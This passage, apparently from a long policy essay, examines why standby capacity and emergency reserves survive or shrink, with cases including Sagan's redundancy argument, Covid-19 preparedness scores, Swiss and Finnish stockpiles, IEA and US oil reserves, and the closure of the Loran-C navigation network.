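In the San Francisco Bay Area, separate agencies ran the buses and the rapid rail line. Two long strikes stopped the buses, and mechanical faults and labour disputes disrupted the trains. The agencies were almost completely independent, so trouble at one did not spread to the other, and the two together were more reliable than either alone.

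In Washington, a single agency ran both the buses and the railway, and Bendor expected it to do worse. It was more reliable than he expected, largely because its engineers had chosen a conservative design. Cutting the bus routes parallel to the railway also saved several million dollars a year. But for several years managers concentrated on finishing the rail system and neglected the buses and their riders.

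In Minneapolis–St. Paul, two regional agencies duplicated transit planning by putting forward rival designs. This gave the state legislature more time to consider the choice and led to a final design nobody had imagined at the start. The rivalry also became unpleasantly personal.

Three places that differ in so many ways cannot show whether the pattern is general, and Washington is partly evidence against duplication, since good design there served some of the same purpose. The Bay Area had a harder test in 1989, when the Loma Prieta earthquake closed the Bay Bridge and many commuters switched to trains or drove over other bridges. Access Magazine's *Redundancy the Lesson from the Loma Prieta Earthquake* describes the capacity of the rail tunnel under the bay as huge and underused. Nobody had to defend that spare capacity in a budget as an emergency reserve, because the tunnel carried paying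 passengers every day.

### Sagan's case against adding more

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan argued that extra units can make a system less safe. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials hurried to add guards at nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that this could backfire.

Sagan explained part of the danger with aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep a plane in the air if the others stop, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. He assumed that 40% of engine failures are catastrophic in this way. If each engine failed 10% of the time, an unrealistically high rate that keeps the arithmetic simple, a plane would be lost 10% of the time with one engine, 8.2% with two, 11.5% with three and 15.1% with four. Two engines are also best at realistic failure rates. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines, according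 to the passages from Sagan in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*.

An ordinary common-cause failure only limits how much extra units can help. In Sagan's example, each added engine could also catch fire and disable all the others, so adding engines eventually does harm. Similarly, each added guard could be an insider who helps the attackers.

Sagan's other two worries concern people who know they have backup. Guards may pay less attention if they expect a colleague to notice an intruder. People may also take risks they would otherwise avoid, and Sagan sees the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example. Managers at Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, at first supported postponing the launch because cold weather might stiffen a rubber seal. Four senior managers changed their minds after a NASA official reminded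 them that there was a second seal, but the cold stiffened both seals. Other researchers attribute the decision to pressure to launch or to NASA's gradual acceptance of abnormal results, so Challenger is a disputed example.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had data on how strong these effects are. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn changed only the rule for how effectiveness falls as guards are added. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

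| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Six guards are useless under Sagan's rule but much better than one under Bunn's milder rules. Bunn finds Sagan's version less plausible, since many facilities around the world employ large numbers of guards. He also thinks adding guards could make each one more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight. Bunn proposed measuring the effect in the mock attacks that American nuclear plants must already undergo.

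Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, put Sagan's ideas into a computer simulation. Officials in the model hire more guards whenever security seems too low, but their capacity to supervise the guards stays fixed. Security rises at first, then falls before reaching its target, because more insiders get in. Shirking makes this worse. Overconfidence does not cause a fall by itself, but it leaves the site more exposed to an insider. The simulation shows what follows from Sagan's assumptions but does not test whether real guards behave that way.

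Sagan's argument is a good reason to be careful about adding people to active duty. It is a much weaker reason to empty a stockpile, because extra masks, unlike extra people, cannot commit sabotage. Shirking does affect stockpiles, though, as when American hospitals and states relied on masks held by others. A central reserve can lead others to drop their own, and if it then shrinks, the country may be worse off than if the reserve had never existed.

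### Did prepared countries do better against Covid-19?

Covid-19 reached nearly every country, prepared or not, so comparing countries avoids looking only at failures. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which scores each country's ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. If preparation works, countries with higher scores should have lost fewer people.

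Early studies did not find this. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that neither the GHS Index nor the World Health Organization's scores correlated with how fast countries detected COVID-19 or how many people died. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that the relationship changed over time in the major EU countries and the United Kingdom. Higher scores were at first associated with more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores were associated with fewer deaths (−0.55).

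Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries also had more complete data on infections and deaths. If two countries each lose 2 people per 1,000, and one records 90% of the deaths while the other records 30%, the first appears to have three times the death rate.

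An earlier study, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), corrected for this by using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, and adjusted for age. According to a summary on the GHS Index website, the vast majority of countries with strong capacity had lower death rates than less prepared ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative helped create the index and its staff co-wrote the study, so independent results carry more weight.

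The largest of those, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), found no link. It estimated infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021, removed the effects of age, income, climate and other background conditions, and compared the remaining differences with 12 preparedness measures and seven measures of health-care capacity. Neither the preparedness scores nor hospital beds per person mattered much, but countries where people trusted each other more had fewer infections. If every country had had at least Denmark's level of trust between people, and if trust caused the difference, there would have been about 40% fewer infections.

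Income may account for much of the disagreement. Rich countries score higher but also have other advantages, and controlling for income may remove some of the benefit of preparations that only rich countries can afford. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries and found that higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link weakened when they compared advanced economies only with each other, and emerging economies only with each other. They used the 2021 edition of the index, so the scores may partly reflect what countries did after the pandemic began.

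PHCC, a New Zealand public health group, reports that higher preparedness scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality except in island countries, perhaps because islands could close their borders whatever their score. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) found mostly no association between US states' preparedness and deaths in 2020.

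Preparedness probably helped somewhat outside island countries, but much of the apparent benefit may come from being rich and well governed. This evidence doesn't settle whether stockpiling masks saves lives, because the GHS Index combines surveillance, hospital capacity, political stability and much else, so a country that had emptied its warehouses could still have scored well. Jang and colleagues found that only early detection and the stability of the wider society had a clear link with deaths in 2021.

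### Which reserves seem most likely to shrink?

A reserve seems most likely to be cut if it is a physical stock that spoils, guards against only one kind of threat and has no daily users. We can check this against what happened to some reserves and duplicated services.

| Reserve or duplicate | Spoils in storage? | Mainly for one threat? | Daily users? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American and French masks | Yes | Yes | No | Ran down |
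| California's mobile hospitals | Partly | No | No | Lost their upkeep |
| Sweden's food and medicine stocks | Yes | Yes | No | State disposed of them |
| American smallpox vaccine and anthrax drugs | Yes | Yes | No | State kept buying |
| Sweden's oil stocks | Slowly | No | No | State kept some |
| San Francisco's rail tunnel | No | No | Yes | Had room to spare in 1989 |
| Overlapping American federal programmes | No | No | Yes | Multiplied |

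A lack of daily users is the best-supported cause. Every reserve in the table that disappeared had no daily users, while the duplicates with passengers, staff or clients survived. Spoilage is also plausible, because an official can let perishable stock expire by doing nothing, whereas closing a tunnel takes a decision that people will notice. The evidence is weaker that single-purpose reserves are more vulnerable, since California's hospitals were useful in almost any disaster and still lost their funding. Whether a reserve is physical may matter little, since Sweden also let its training of civil conscripts lapse.

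The pattern in these cases is a reasonable guide to which reserves may be at risk, but a poor basis for predicting whether any particular one will be cut. The table has only seven rows, most of them from well-known cases, and features such as spoilage and the lack of daily users tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. Smallpox vaccine has all the features of a vulnerable reserve, but the United States kept buying it. Its makers have almost no other customer, which gives them a strong reason to defend the purchases. Sweden's oil stocks had no daily users either, but international rules required the state to keep a minimum.

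## Which arrangements kept standby capacity funded through long calm periods?

When Sweden got rid of its emergency stocks in 2004, it kept some oil because an international agreement and EU rules required it to. No official had to defend that oil in the yearly budget. Other arrangements protect reserves in a similar way, including the capacity markets that pay power plants to be available. Four long-lived reserves show how well such protection works: Finland's emergency supply fund, Switzerland's compulsory stocks, the oil stocks that members of the International Energy Agency (IEA) must hold, and the United States' Strategic Petroleum Reserve. The American reserve has the weakest protection of the four, and Congress has repeatedly sold parts of it to raise money.

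### Finland's levy on energy

Finland imports 80% of its medicines, and its law requires stocks of about 1,400 of them, enough to last 3 to 12 months, Hägglund reports. The National Emergency Supply Agency, which runs the wider system, had about 50 staff in 2020, when its Swedish counterpart had 1,000. The Finnish agency has since grown to about 100 staff and works through some 1,500 companies and other bodies, according to its slides (National Emergency Supply Agency, 2025).

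Until 2026 the National Emergency Supply Agency paid its costs from the National Emergency Supply Fund, which is outside the state budget. The money came mainly from a levy that the state collected along with its taxes on petrol, diesel, heating fuels and electricity. The levy was about 0.5% of the retail price, according to the agency's *Finances*, and came to 0.68 cents on a litre of petrol.

The levy did not need a yearly vote, but it still lost value. The National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025) found that its yearly income after inflation had almost halved since the early 2000s and no longer covered the cost of stockpiling. The decline was probably because the levy was a fixed sum per litre or tonne, charged mainly on fossil fuels. At 2% inflation, a fixed sum loses about a third of its value in 20 years. If people also buy a quarter less fuel,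 income after inflation halves.

Because the fund was outside the budget, it was also used to cover other agencies' costs. Some government agencies had set aside nothing for critical work, so the emergency supply agency paid for it from the fund, including the salaries of officials at the National Cyber Security Centre. The audit office also questioned the fund's support for Virve, a radio network that Finnish authorities share. Ministries did not track what they spent on security of supply, and the government had set goals without saying what they would cost. The fund was safe from yearly cuts, but few people could tell whether it had enough money.

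Since April 2026 the national budget has paid the agency's running costs, while the fund still pays for stocks and other preparations (National Emergency Supply Agency, *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply*, 2026). The levy now falls mainly on electricity. According to the agency's *Funding*, it should bring in about €66 million in 2026 and €92 million in 2027, compared with €38.3 million in 2024. The government proposed the law before the audit office published its conclusions, so the audit did not prompt it. If the new levy is again a fixed sum per unit, somebody will have to keep raising it. The agency's staff costs now need approval in the budget every year.

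Protected money did not make the agency good at buying in a crisis. In 2020 it ordered respirators and masks, but only 230,000 respirators (a third of the order) and 2 million masks arrived, and they were not good enough for hospitals. These figures come from Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, so they may be unreliable. The audit office's findings suggest the agency's controls are still weak. Since 2020 the chief executive has decided nearly all of the agency's guidelines, and the board has not carried out its legal duties on risk management.

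### Switzerland's compulsory stocks

Private firms hold Switzerland's reserves. A company that imports more than a minimum amount of certain foods, fuels, medicines or fertilisers must keep some in reserve, and it remains the owner. The government usually sets the amount to cover a given period of average national demand. According to the Federal Office for National Economic Supply's *Report on Strategic Stockpiling 2023* (2023), the period is three to four months for basic foods, four and a half months for petrol, diesel and heating oil, and three months for aviation fuel.

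The firms in each industry pay into a guarantee fund, which compensates those that hold stocks for storage costs and for falls in the price of the goods. Consumers bear the cost through slightly higher prices. The cost was 116 million francs in 2022, or 13 francs a person. The government also guarantees the bank loans that firms use to buy the goods, so they can borrow cheaply. If a guarantee fund runs short, the *National Economic Supply Act* (droit-bilingue.ch) provides for the federal government to take on costs.

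Swiss importers must all contribute to the reserve, so none can undercut the others by skipping it. This avoids the problem that discouraged American makers of IV fluid from keeping spare production lines. Inspectors can also count the stock.

Firms regularly sell the stored goods through their normal channels and replace them, so the goods do not expire in the warehouse. The system works badly when firms cannot do this. Switzerland gave up its compulsory stocks of forage seed in the 1990s, partly because firms could not sell the seed fast enough and lost a lot of it.

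Switzerland also uses its reserves. Between 2019 and 2022, it drew on its compulsory stocks of medicines 416 times, about twice a week, and the federal office reports that hospitals always had the medication they needed. The office was assessing its own system, but that is a large number of releases for a stock worth only 51 million francs, out of 3.6 billion for all compulsory stocks. In 2022, when low water on the Rhine and strikes in France held up imports, the government also released 175,000 cubic metres of diesel and 188,000 of heating oil.

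Planners can size a stock by how long it would take to switch suppliers, as with Switzerland's blood bags. Two companies supply all of the country's blood bag systems, and a blood service that had to switch from one to the other would need about four to eight weeks to adapt its equipment. The stocks cover three months, which leaves some weeks to spare.

Even so, Switzerland cut its reserves considerably in calm years. The yearly cost fell from 43 francs a person in 1995 to 17 in 2005 and has stayed at 12 to 15 since 2010. Low interest rates account for some of the saving, but the government also reduced the food and oil stocks. It made these cuts openly. It also kept the organisations, the warehouses and the legal duty, so it can raise the quantities again. In 2023 it consulted on a new method that would raise the grain reserve by about half, so that the country could feed itself for up to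 twelve months, until the next growing season.

The Swiss federal office proposed to drop the compulsory coffee stock because coffee is not vital for human life. Global Coffee Report's *Switzerland's survival stash* reports that the companies required to store the coffee objected, and describes the stockpiles as government-subsidised. The government kept the requirement at three months' demand, about 18,800 tonnes. Firms compensated for holding a reserve have an interest in defending it, so it can survive even if the country doesn't need it.

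### The Swiss ethanol store

Alcosuisse, a state-owned seller with a monopoly on importing ethanol into Switzerland, kept 8,000 to 10,000 tonnes in store, about three months' normal demand, to smooth its sales. Ethanol is the alcohol in most hand disinfectant, and Switzerland had no compulsory stock of it. The government sold Alcosuisse to a private firm in 2018 and opened the market to competition on 1 January 2019. The store ended when the monopoly did, according to *Ethanolpflichtlagerverordnung*, a federal office's explanation of a later proposal to restore the store (Bundesamt für wirtschaftliche Landesversorgung).

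Ethanol ran short soon after Covid-19 arrived in early 2020. On 28 February the authorities temporarily allowed firms to make disinfectant from Swiss wine, spirits and fruit, though not for use in health care. Ethanol sales during the first wave were up to 65% higher than in earlier years and still did not meet demand.

Swissinfo's *Swiss face shortage of ethanol for disinfectant after abandoning stockpile* linked the shortage to the 2018 decision. The link is real but easy to overstate, because Alcosuisse still had about two months' normal demand in store when the pandemic began. The federal office thinks some production might have stopped without that stock and the remaining imports. If normal demand was 3,000 tonnes a month and imports held steady, two months' stock could have covered a 65% rise in sales for about three months, and three months' stock for about four and a half. The old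 store would have helped, but it might not have been enough.

In October 2020 the Swiss government paid a private firm to hold 6,000 tonnes of ethanol, with storage costs capped at 465,000 francs a year, or about 5 centimes a person. Bloomberg's *Switzerland Restores Strategic Ethanol Reserve Two Years After Emptying It* put the total approved for this interim arrangement at 5.82 million francs. The government planned to replace it from 2022 with a compulsory stock of 10,000 tonnes, paid for by importers. But one company dominates the Swiss market, and in 2023 the government was still relying on its contract for 6,000 tonnes. The ethanol reserve therefore depends on federal money, unlike most Swiss reserves.

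The old store did not depend on the yearly budget, and Alcosuisse rotated its stock through daily sales, but no law required anyone to keep it. Responsibility for Sweden's medicine supply lapsed in the same way when its state pharmacy monopoly ended. A reserve that exists only because it suits one organisation can disappear when that organisation changes, without anyone deciding that the country no longer needs it.

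### Oil stocks under a treaty

Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after the 1973 oil crisis. Its founding treaty requires each member to hold oil stocks worth at least 90 days of its net imports. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* describes three ways of doing this. The government can own the stocks, as in the United States; a special agency can hold them, as in Germany; or the law can require oil companies to hold them, as in Britain, Sweden and Switzerland. Members review one another's arrangements every five years, and the IEA has run regular emergency exercises since 2002.

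IEA members' oil stocks have lasted through some long calm periods. Members first released oil together in 1991, 17 years after the IEA began, and did not do so again until 2005. The releases of 2011 and 2022 were 11 years apart.

The largest test came in 2026, when war with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. IEA members then held over 1.2 billion barrels in emergency stocks, and companies held another 600 million under government obligation, according to the IEA (2026). On 11 March members agreed to release 400 million barrels, by far the largest release in the agency's history. The IEA (2026) later listed pledges of 426 million, including 280 million from public stocks and 119 million from companies. By November members had released 349 million barrels, and the agency expected the total to reach about 420 million by the end of February 2027, according to Al Bayan's *وكالة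 الطاقة الدولية*.

The release did not prevent a price shock. Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose above $126 a barrel in late April, according to BOE Report's *Strategic oil reserve buying set to support crude demand through 2028* (2026). But the oil was still available after decades in which most of it sat unused, unlike the American and French mask stockpiles.

One weakness of the treaty is that members may count oil that companies hold for their own business. If a country must hold 90 million barrels and its refiners would keep 30 million anyway to run their plants, the treaty adds only 60 million. Many members also hold well above the minimum, and how fast they refill that extra oil depends on prices and budgets, which is why analysts expect Japan and South Korea to rebuild gradually.

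Governments may also be tempted to use the stocks to lower prices. The IEA insists that they are not a tool for price intervention, but the Swiss federal office describes the March 2022 release as an action "to influence the price of oil products". In October 2026 IEA members backed a faster release after the G7 countries had agreed to one under pressure from the Trump administration, which faced high diesel prices before the midterm elections, according to The National's *IEA members support faster release of reserve oil stocks* (2026). There was a real disruption at the time, so the pressure does not show that the release was wrong, but it does show that a government may press for a release when voters are unhappy about prices.

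### How Congress sold the American oil reserve

The United States set up its Strategic Petroleum Reserve in 1975. The federal government owns the oil and stores it in salt caverns along the Gulf of Mexico. Nobody has ever settled how much the reserve should hold. Studies in the 1970s recommended anything from 250 million to more than 1 billion barrels, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Congress authorised storage of up to 1 billion barrels but did not require that much.

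In 1996 Congress ordered the sale of 23 million barrels from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve to reduce the budget deficit, according to a document from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. *New legislation affects U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (U.S. Energy Information Administration, 2015) reports that a 2015 law authorised the sale of 58 million barrels, also to reduce the deficit. Another law that year authorised the sale of 66 million to support the fund that pays for highways, according to Energy Bulletin. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act, a law on medical research, added 25 million.

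The first 10 million or so barrels sold under the Cures Act raised $449.2 million in 2017, or about $45 a barrel, according to the Washington Examiner's *The recent history of Congress using the Strategic Petroleum Reserve*. At 4% annual interest, that $45 would have grown to about $64 by 2026, when American crude came close to $120. If the government had kept the oil, it might have sold it in the crisis for nearly twice that $64, before subtracting the cost of nine more years of storage.

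Congress had a reasonable argument for a smaller reserve, because the country was producing more oil and importing less, which reduced its 90-day stockholding obligation. In October 2019 the United States became a net exporter for the first time in records going back to 1977, and net exporters have no obligation to hold stocks (Oil & Gas 360, *Recent legislation would reduce the U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve*, 2021). But a country that exports oil still pays the world price for it, and American petrol reached $4.56 a gallon in 2026.

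| Date | Barrels in the reserve (millions) | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2017 | 695 | The reserve was 97% full |
| October 2021 | 618 | The government had sold oil to raise money |
| End of 2024 | 394 | It had also released 180 million after Russia invaded Ukraine |
| Mid-March 2026 | 415 | It had bought some back |
| 27 November 2026 | 270 | It was releasing 172 million during the Iran war |

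The figure for the start of 2017 comes from Oil & Energy, the end-of-2024 figure from the Congressional Research Service, and the March 2026 figure from *US strategic oil reserve falls to lowest level since 1982* (Avcioglu, 2026). Between 2017 and the end of 2024, the reserve fell by about 301 million barrels. The emergency release accounts for 180 million of that, and the other 121 million is roughly what the government sold for other reasons minus what it bought back. Without those other sales, the reserve would have held about 390 million barrels in November 2026 instead of 270 million.

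The reserve's caverns need some oil to keep working, and below some point the remaining oil comes out more slowly. Analysts expected the reserve to fall to about 240 million barrels, close to the minimum needed to operate it, according to Scripps News' *US emergency oil stockpile plunges to lows not seen since 1982*. One of the analysts, Bob McNally, blamed both parties for selling oil to raise money, but also thought the Biden administration had released too much in 2022.

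The US government has found a way to refill its oil reserve without asking Congress for money. In 2026 it lent oil to companies, which must return an average of 1.28 barrels for each barrel they borrow. A company gains if the oil price falls by more than about 22%, because 1.28 barrels then cost less than one did when the company borrowed it. Brent fell by 38% between late April and early July. If the government lent all 172 million barrels on these terms, it would get back about 220 million.

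Congress can still order more sales of the oil, though it has sometimes held back. In December 2022, after a proposal from the Energy Department, it cancelled 140 million barrels of sales it had ordered earlier, according to The Hill's *US to move forward with scheduled 26M barrel sale*. Even after that, the Congressional Research Service projected in 2025 that the remaining sales would help bring the reserve down to about 335 million barrels by the end of 2031.

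### Which protections held up?

Besides the four arrangements, the table includes the Swiss ethanol store to show what happened to a reserve with only some of the protections.

| Reserve | Who pays | Who holds it | What sets its size | Who checks it | How it weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's emergency supplies | Energy users, through a levy | The agency and firms | The law, for medicines | National audit office | The levy lost almost half its real value |
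| Swiss compulsory stocks | Importers, then consumers | Importers | The government, mostly as months of demand | Federal office and industry bodies | The government cut quantities |
| Swiss ethanol store, until 2018 | The state seller, from its sales | The state seller | The seller's own needs | Nobody outside, as far as is known | It lapsed when the state sold the business |
| IEA oil stocks | Varies by country | Governments, agencies or oil companies | 90 days of net imports | Other members | Countries can count ordinary business stocks |
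| American oil reserve | Federal taxpayers | Federal government | Congress | Congress and IEA members | Congress sold oil to raise money |

Paying for a reserve outside the yearly budget prevents the most obvious kind of cut, but it does not preserve the value of the funding. Finland's levy lost almost half of its value without anyone cutting it. Budget funding does not always fail either, since the American reserve depended on the ordinary budget and was still nearly full in 2017.

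Ownership may matter as much as the source of the money. Congress could sell the oil to pay for highways because the government owned it. The Swiss parliament cannot do this with its country's fuel reserve, which belongs to the importers. Crude oil is also unusually tempting to sell because there is always a buyer, whereas California's mobile hospitals would not have sold for much.

A **quantity fixed in law or treaty** has the best evidence behind it. Switzerland's ethanol store had no legal minimum and disappeared, while its compulsory stocks shrank but survived. Sweden kept its oil stocks and disposed of its food stocks. The rule has to suit its purpose, though. The American oil obligation was based on net imports, a poor measure of how much a country would suffer from an oil shock, and it fell to zero while Americans still burned huge amounts of oil. A government can also change its own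 rule more easily than a treaty, as the Swiss cuts show.

**Rotating stock through daily sales** helps with goods that spoil. A Swiss importer sells its oldest rice and buys more, whereas France kept surgical masks in storage for years and they failed together. Rotation makes little difference to crude oil, which keeps for decades in a salt cavern, and it did not save the ethanol store.

**Regular use or exercises** can show in calm years that a reserve works. The Swiss medicine stocks are the best example, though a reserve that fills two gaps a week may be partly empty when a large crisis comes. The IEA's exercises use imagined disruptions to test how members communicate and collect data and to train officials in the release process, but they do not test whether the oil would arrive. Regular use does not guarantee that a reserve is protected from cuts. Congress sold large amounts of oil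 from the American reserve between 1996 and 2021, even though the government lent out oil from it 12 times in those years.

There is less evidence that **an outside checker** prevents decline. Finland's levy had been losing value for about two decades by the time the audit office reported on it, and the government had already proposed a remedy. IEA members can review American stocks, but they cannot object to sales by a country with no obligation to hold stocks. In Switzerland, industry bodies carry out some of the inspections and also represent the firms they inspect.

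**An organised constituency**, a group that benefits from a reserve and will defend it, seems effective at keeping the reserve funded, whether or not the reserve is important. Such groups probably helped keep American smallpox vaccine and Swiss coffee in stock, though only the vaccine would matter much in a disaster. Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency has company representatives on its board, which gives firms a reason to support the system and a chance to shape it in their own interest. No comparable group seems to have fought the American oil sales.

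Four cases cannot prove that any one of these features is decisive, especially as several of them often occur together. These reserves also appear here because they lasted, and similar arrangements that governments quietly abolished would be much harder to find. Finland has a long border with Russia and Switzerland has no coast, so both may instead have kept reserves because their voters kept worrying about supply. The ethanol comparison is the most informative because it stays within one country, but it covers only one product.

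All four arrangements also mainly protect goods. An inspector can count barrels, and a firm can sell old stock and replace it. Neither method works for the skills of trained people, on which human fallback would depend.

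## What happens to a backup once the main system outperforms it?

Oil from a Swiss reserve is as good as oil fresh from the refinery, but some backups are older methods that people keep after something better has taken over the daily work. Paper charts on a ship with satellite navigation are an example. Daily users seem to protect standby capacity from cuts, and a backup of this kind gradually loses them. It also looks more outdated each time the main system improves.

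The value of a backup is roughly the chance that the main system fails times the loss the backup would then prevent. If engineers make failures five times rarer and nothing else changes, the backup is worth a fifth as much. But people rely more on a system that works well. If ten times as much activity comes to depend on the main system, the backup is worth twice as much as before, even with the rarer failures. The backup's everyday performance matters less than whether it still works when the main system fails.

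### The radio network that satellites replaced

Loran-C was a radio navigation network that the US Coast Guard ran from stations on land. Ships and aircraft worked out their positions from small differences in when the stations' pulses arrived. Atomic clocks kept the signals in time, so telephone companies used them too. According to *The End of an Era* (2010), an account of Loran-C's closure in the measurement journal NCSLI Measure, Sprint/Nextel and other providers once had thousands of Loran receivers between them to keep their networks synchronised if satellite signals failed.

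GPS, the American satellite navigation system, began service in 1993 and became fully operational in 1995. It was more accurate than Loran, covered the whole world and soon had small, cheap receivers. By then makers of navigation equipment had largely moved from Loran to GPS.

GPS has a serious weakness: its signals are so faint when they reach the ground that someone with a modest transmitter can jam them (drown them out) or spoof them (send false ones). Loran's signals were nearly impossible to jam because they came from powerful transmitters, some of more than a megawatt. Loran also used a different frequency and drew its power on the ground instead of from solar panels in space. Few events could have disabled both systems, so Loran was a good protection against common-cause failure even though it was worse for navigation.

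In 2006 the Department of Transportation asked an independent panel whether the country still needed Loran. The panel's chairman, Bradford Parkinson, had been the first chief architect of GPS, so he had no obvious reason to favour its old rival. The panel unanimously recommended finishing a digital upgrade called eLoran and keeping it for 20 years as the national backup for GPS (Parkinson, Doherty and colleagues, 2009, *Independent Assessment Team (IAT) Summary of Initial Findings on eLoran*). eLoran would guide ships into harbour with an accuracy of 10 to 20 metres.

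Senior officials approved the recommendation in March 2007. The Department of Homeland Security, which by then included the Coast Guard, announced it in February 2008. Nextgov's *Obama proposes terminating system that backs up GPS* (2009) reported that about a year later, under a new president, the department's budget cut Loran's funding to zero.

### Was closing Loran-C a saving?

*Terminations, Reductions, and Savings* (2009), from the White House Office of Management and Budget, listed Loran-C for closure on the grounds that it was obsolete, served a small group of long-time users and could not act as a backup for GPS. It put the savings at $36 million in 2010 and $190 million over five years.

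The claim that Loran-C was no backup was largely true of the network as it stood. Parkinson's panel agreed that old receivers could not use the improved signals and that nobody yet sold new ones. Their disagreement was about whether to finish the upgrade. The budget office called the work so far "limited", but the panel estimated that the upgrade was about 70% complete, after $159 million of spending. Engineers had already modernised all 18 transmitters in the lower 48 states.

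| Item, by the panel's figures | Cost |
|---|---|
| Dismantling the existing network | $146 million, once |
| Finishing eLoran, including four new transmitters | $143 million, once |
| Overdue repairs, mostly in Alaska | $289 million over 20 years |
| Running the network with its existing staff | $37 million a year |
| Running eLoran with far fewer staff | $15 million to $20 million a year |

*Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying* (2010), from the foreign policy think tank FPRI, called the $190 million saving dubious because the estimate left out the cost of shutting down, demolishing and cleaning up the sites. If dismantling cost $146 million, the net saving over five years would be only $44 million.

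The panel made the opposite mistake when it argued that eLoran was free because it would avoid the cost of dismantling the network. eLoran would only have postponed that cost. At 4% annual interest, postponing a $146 million bill for 20 years is worth about $79 million, a little over half the bill.

The panel's worst-case estimate for keeping Loran was the existing $37 million a year plus another $20 million a year for five to eight years, or $840 million to $900 million over 20 years. If GPS failed badly once in that time, the backup would have to prevent about $900 million in losses to be worth its cost. That is not a large loss for a national failure. The British government estimates that losing satellite navigation for 24 hours would cost the UK, a much smaller economy, £1.4 billion.

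A local failure is much less costly, and the panel thought local jamming was the main threat. Soon after it reported, Navy technicians in San Diego accidentally blocked GPS reception for about three hours. Two mobile phone base stations shut down, more than 150 others worked less well, and an emergency pager network failed. The system that ships use to avoid collisions also stopped working. Nobody was hurt. Investigators took about 36 hours to estimate the signal's source, and they placed it on the wrong side of the bay.

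Parkinson and colleagues claimed that with eLoran, everyone affected would have had no interruption. This assumes they would all have had eLoran receivers, but the panel had found that most users would not buy a backup voluntarily.

### Why so few users defended it

Manufacturers would not make new receivers without a long-term federal commitment to eLoran, and the lack of receivers made it hard to show what eLoran was worth. The panel thought users would need a commitment of at least 15 years. A combined GPS and eLoran receiver would have cost $700 to $1,000 in small production runs, and possibly less than $100 if makers could sell about 100,000.

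Loran had come close to closure several times since the 1990s, and its supporters had saved it each time. A one-year reprieve kept the transmitters running, but the uncertainty drove users away, because a shipowner has little reason to buy a receiver for a network that may close next year. The panel warned that failing to decide Loran's future amounted to choosing to close it.

No single group of users needed eLoran enough to justify it alone. Aircraft had radio beacons and landing systems, ships had buoys and harbour pilots, and telephone companies had their own clocks. The Coast Guard relied on these alternatives when it closed Loran-C, but they were weaker than they looked. The panel found that local clocks kept good time for between a few seconds and a few hours and often performed poorly, and it could identify no backup for freight companies that tracked goods by GPS. Together, these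 users might have justified eLoran, but each could leave the cost to the others, like the ten towns that would each prefer not to pay for a shared standby unit.

No single agency had a strong interest in Loran either. The Coast Guard paid to run it, while the Federal Aviation Administration received the money for the upgrade. In 2003 the Coast Guard moved from the transport department to Homeland Security, which split the two halves of the programme between departments. A plan to hand eLoran to another part of Homeland Security stalled in Congress in 2008. When the government asked the public about Loran in 2007, nearly all of about 1,000 respondents, including companies and private citizens, wanted to keep it, but people who answer such requests are not a fair sample of taxpayers.

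In October 2009 Congress allowed the closure of Loran on two conditions. The Coast Guard had to certify that ending the signal would not make ships less safe, and Homeland Security had to certify that the country did not need Loran as a backup for GPS. Both did so, but this was a weak check, because the Coast Guard belonged to Homeland Security, which had already proposed the closure.

The U.S. Coast Guard argued in its closure notice, *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010), that Loran-C was not set up as a backup for GPS. That is true but irrelevant, since Loran-C dated from 1957, long before GPS existed. The Coast Guard also argued that officials could study the need for a backup without keeping Loran on air. This was possible, but closing the stations would make a backup more expensive to build if the study found a need for one. On 8 February 2010 the Coast Guard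 switched off 19 of its 24 stations, and it planned to close the rest by October.

### Sixteen years without a replacement

Congress reopened the question in 2014, according to the official legislative history, *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*. In 2018 it passed a law requiring the transport secretary to set up a backup for GPS timing. The duty is "subject to the availability of appropriations", as the text in RNT Foundation's *DOT must establish a terrestrial backup for GPS* (2026) shows. This law is weaker than the rules that protected Sweden's oil stocks, because Congress can stop the duty from applying by not funding it.

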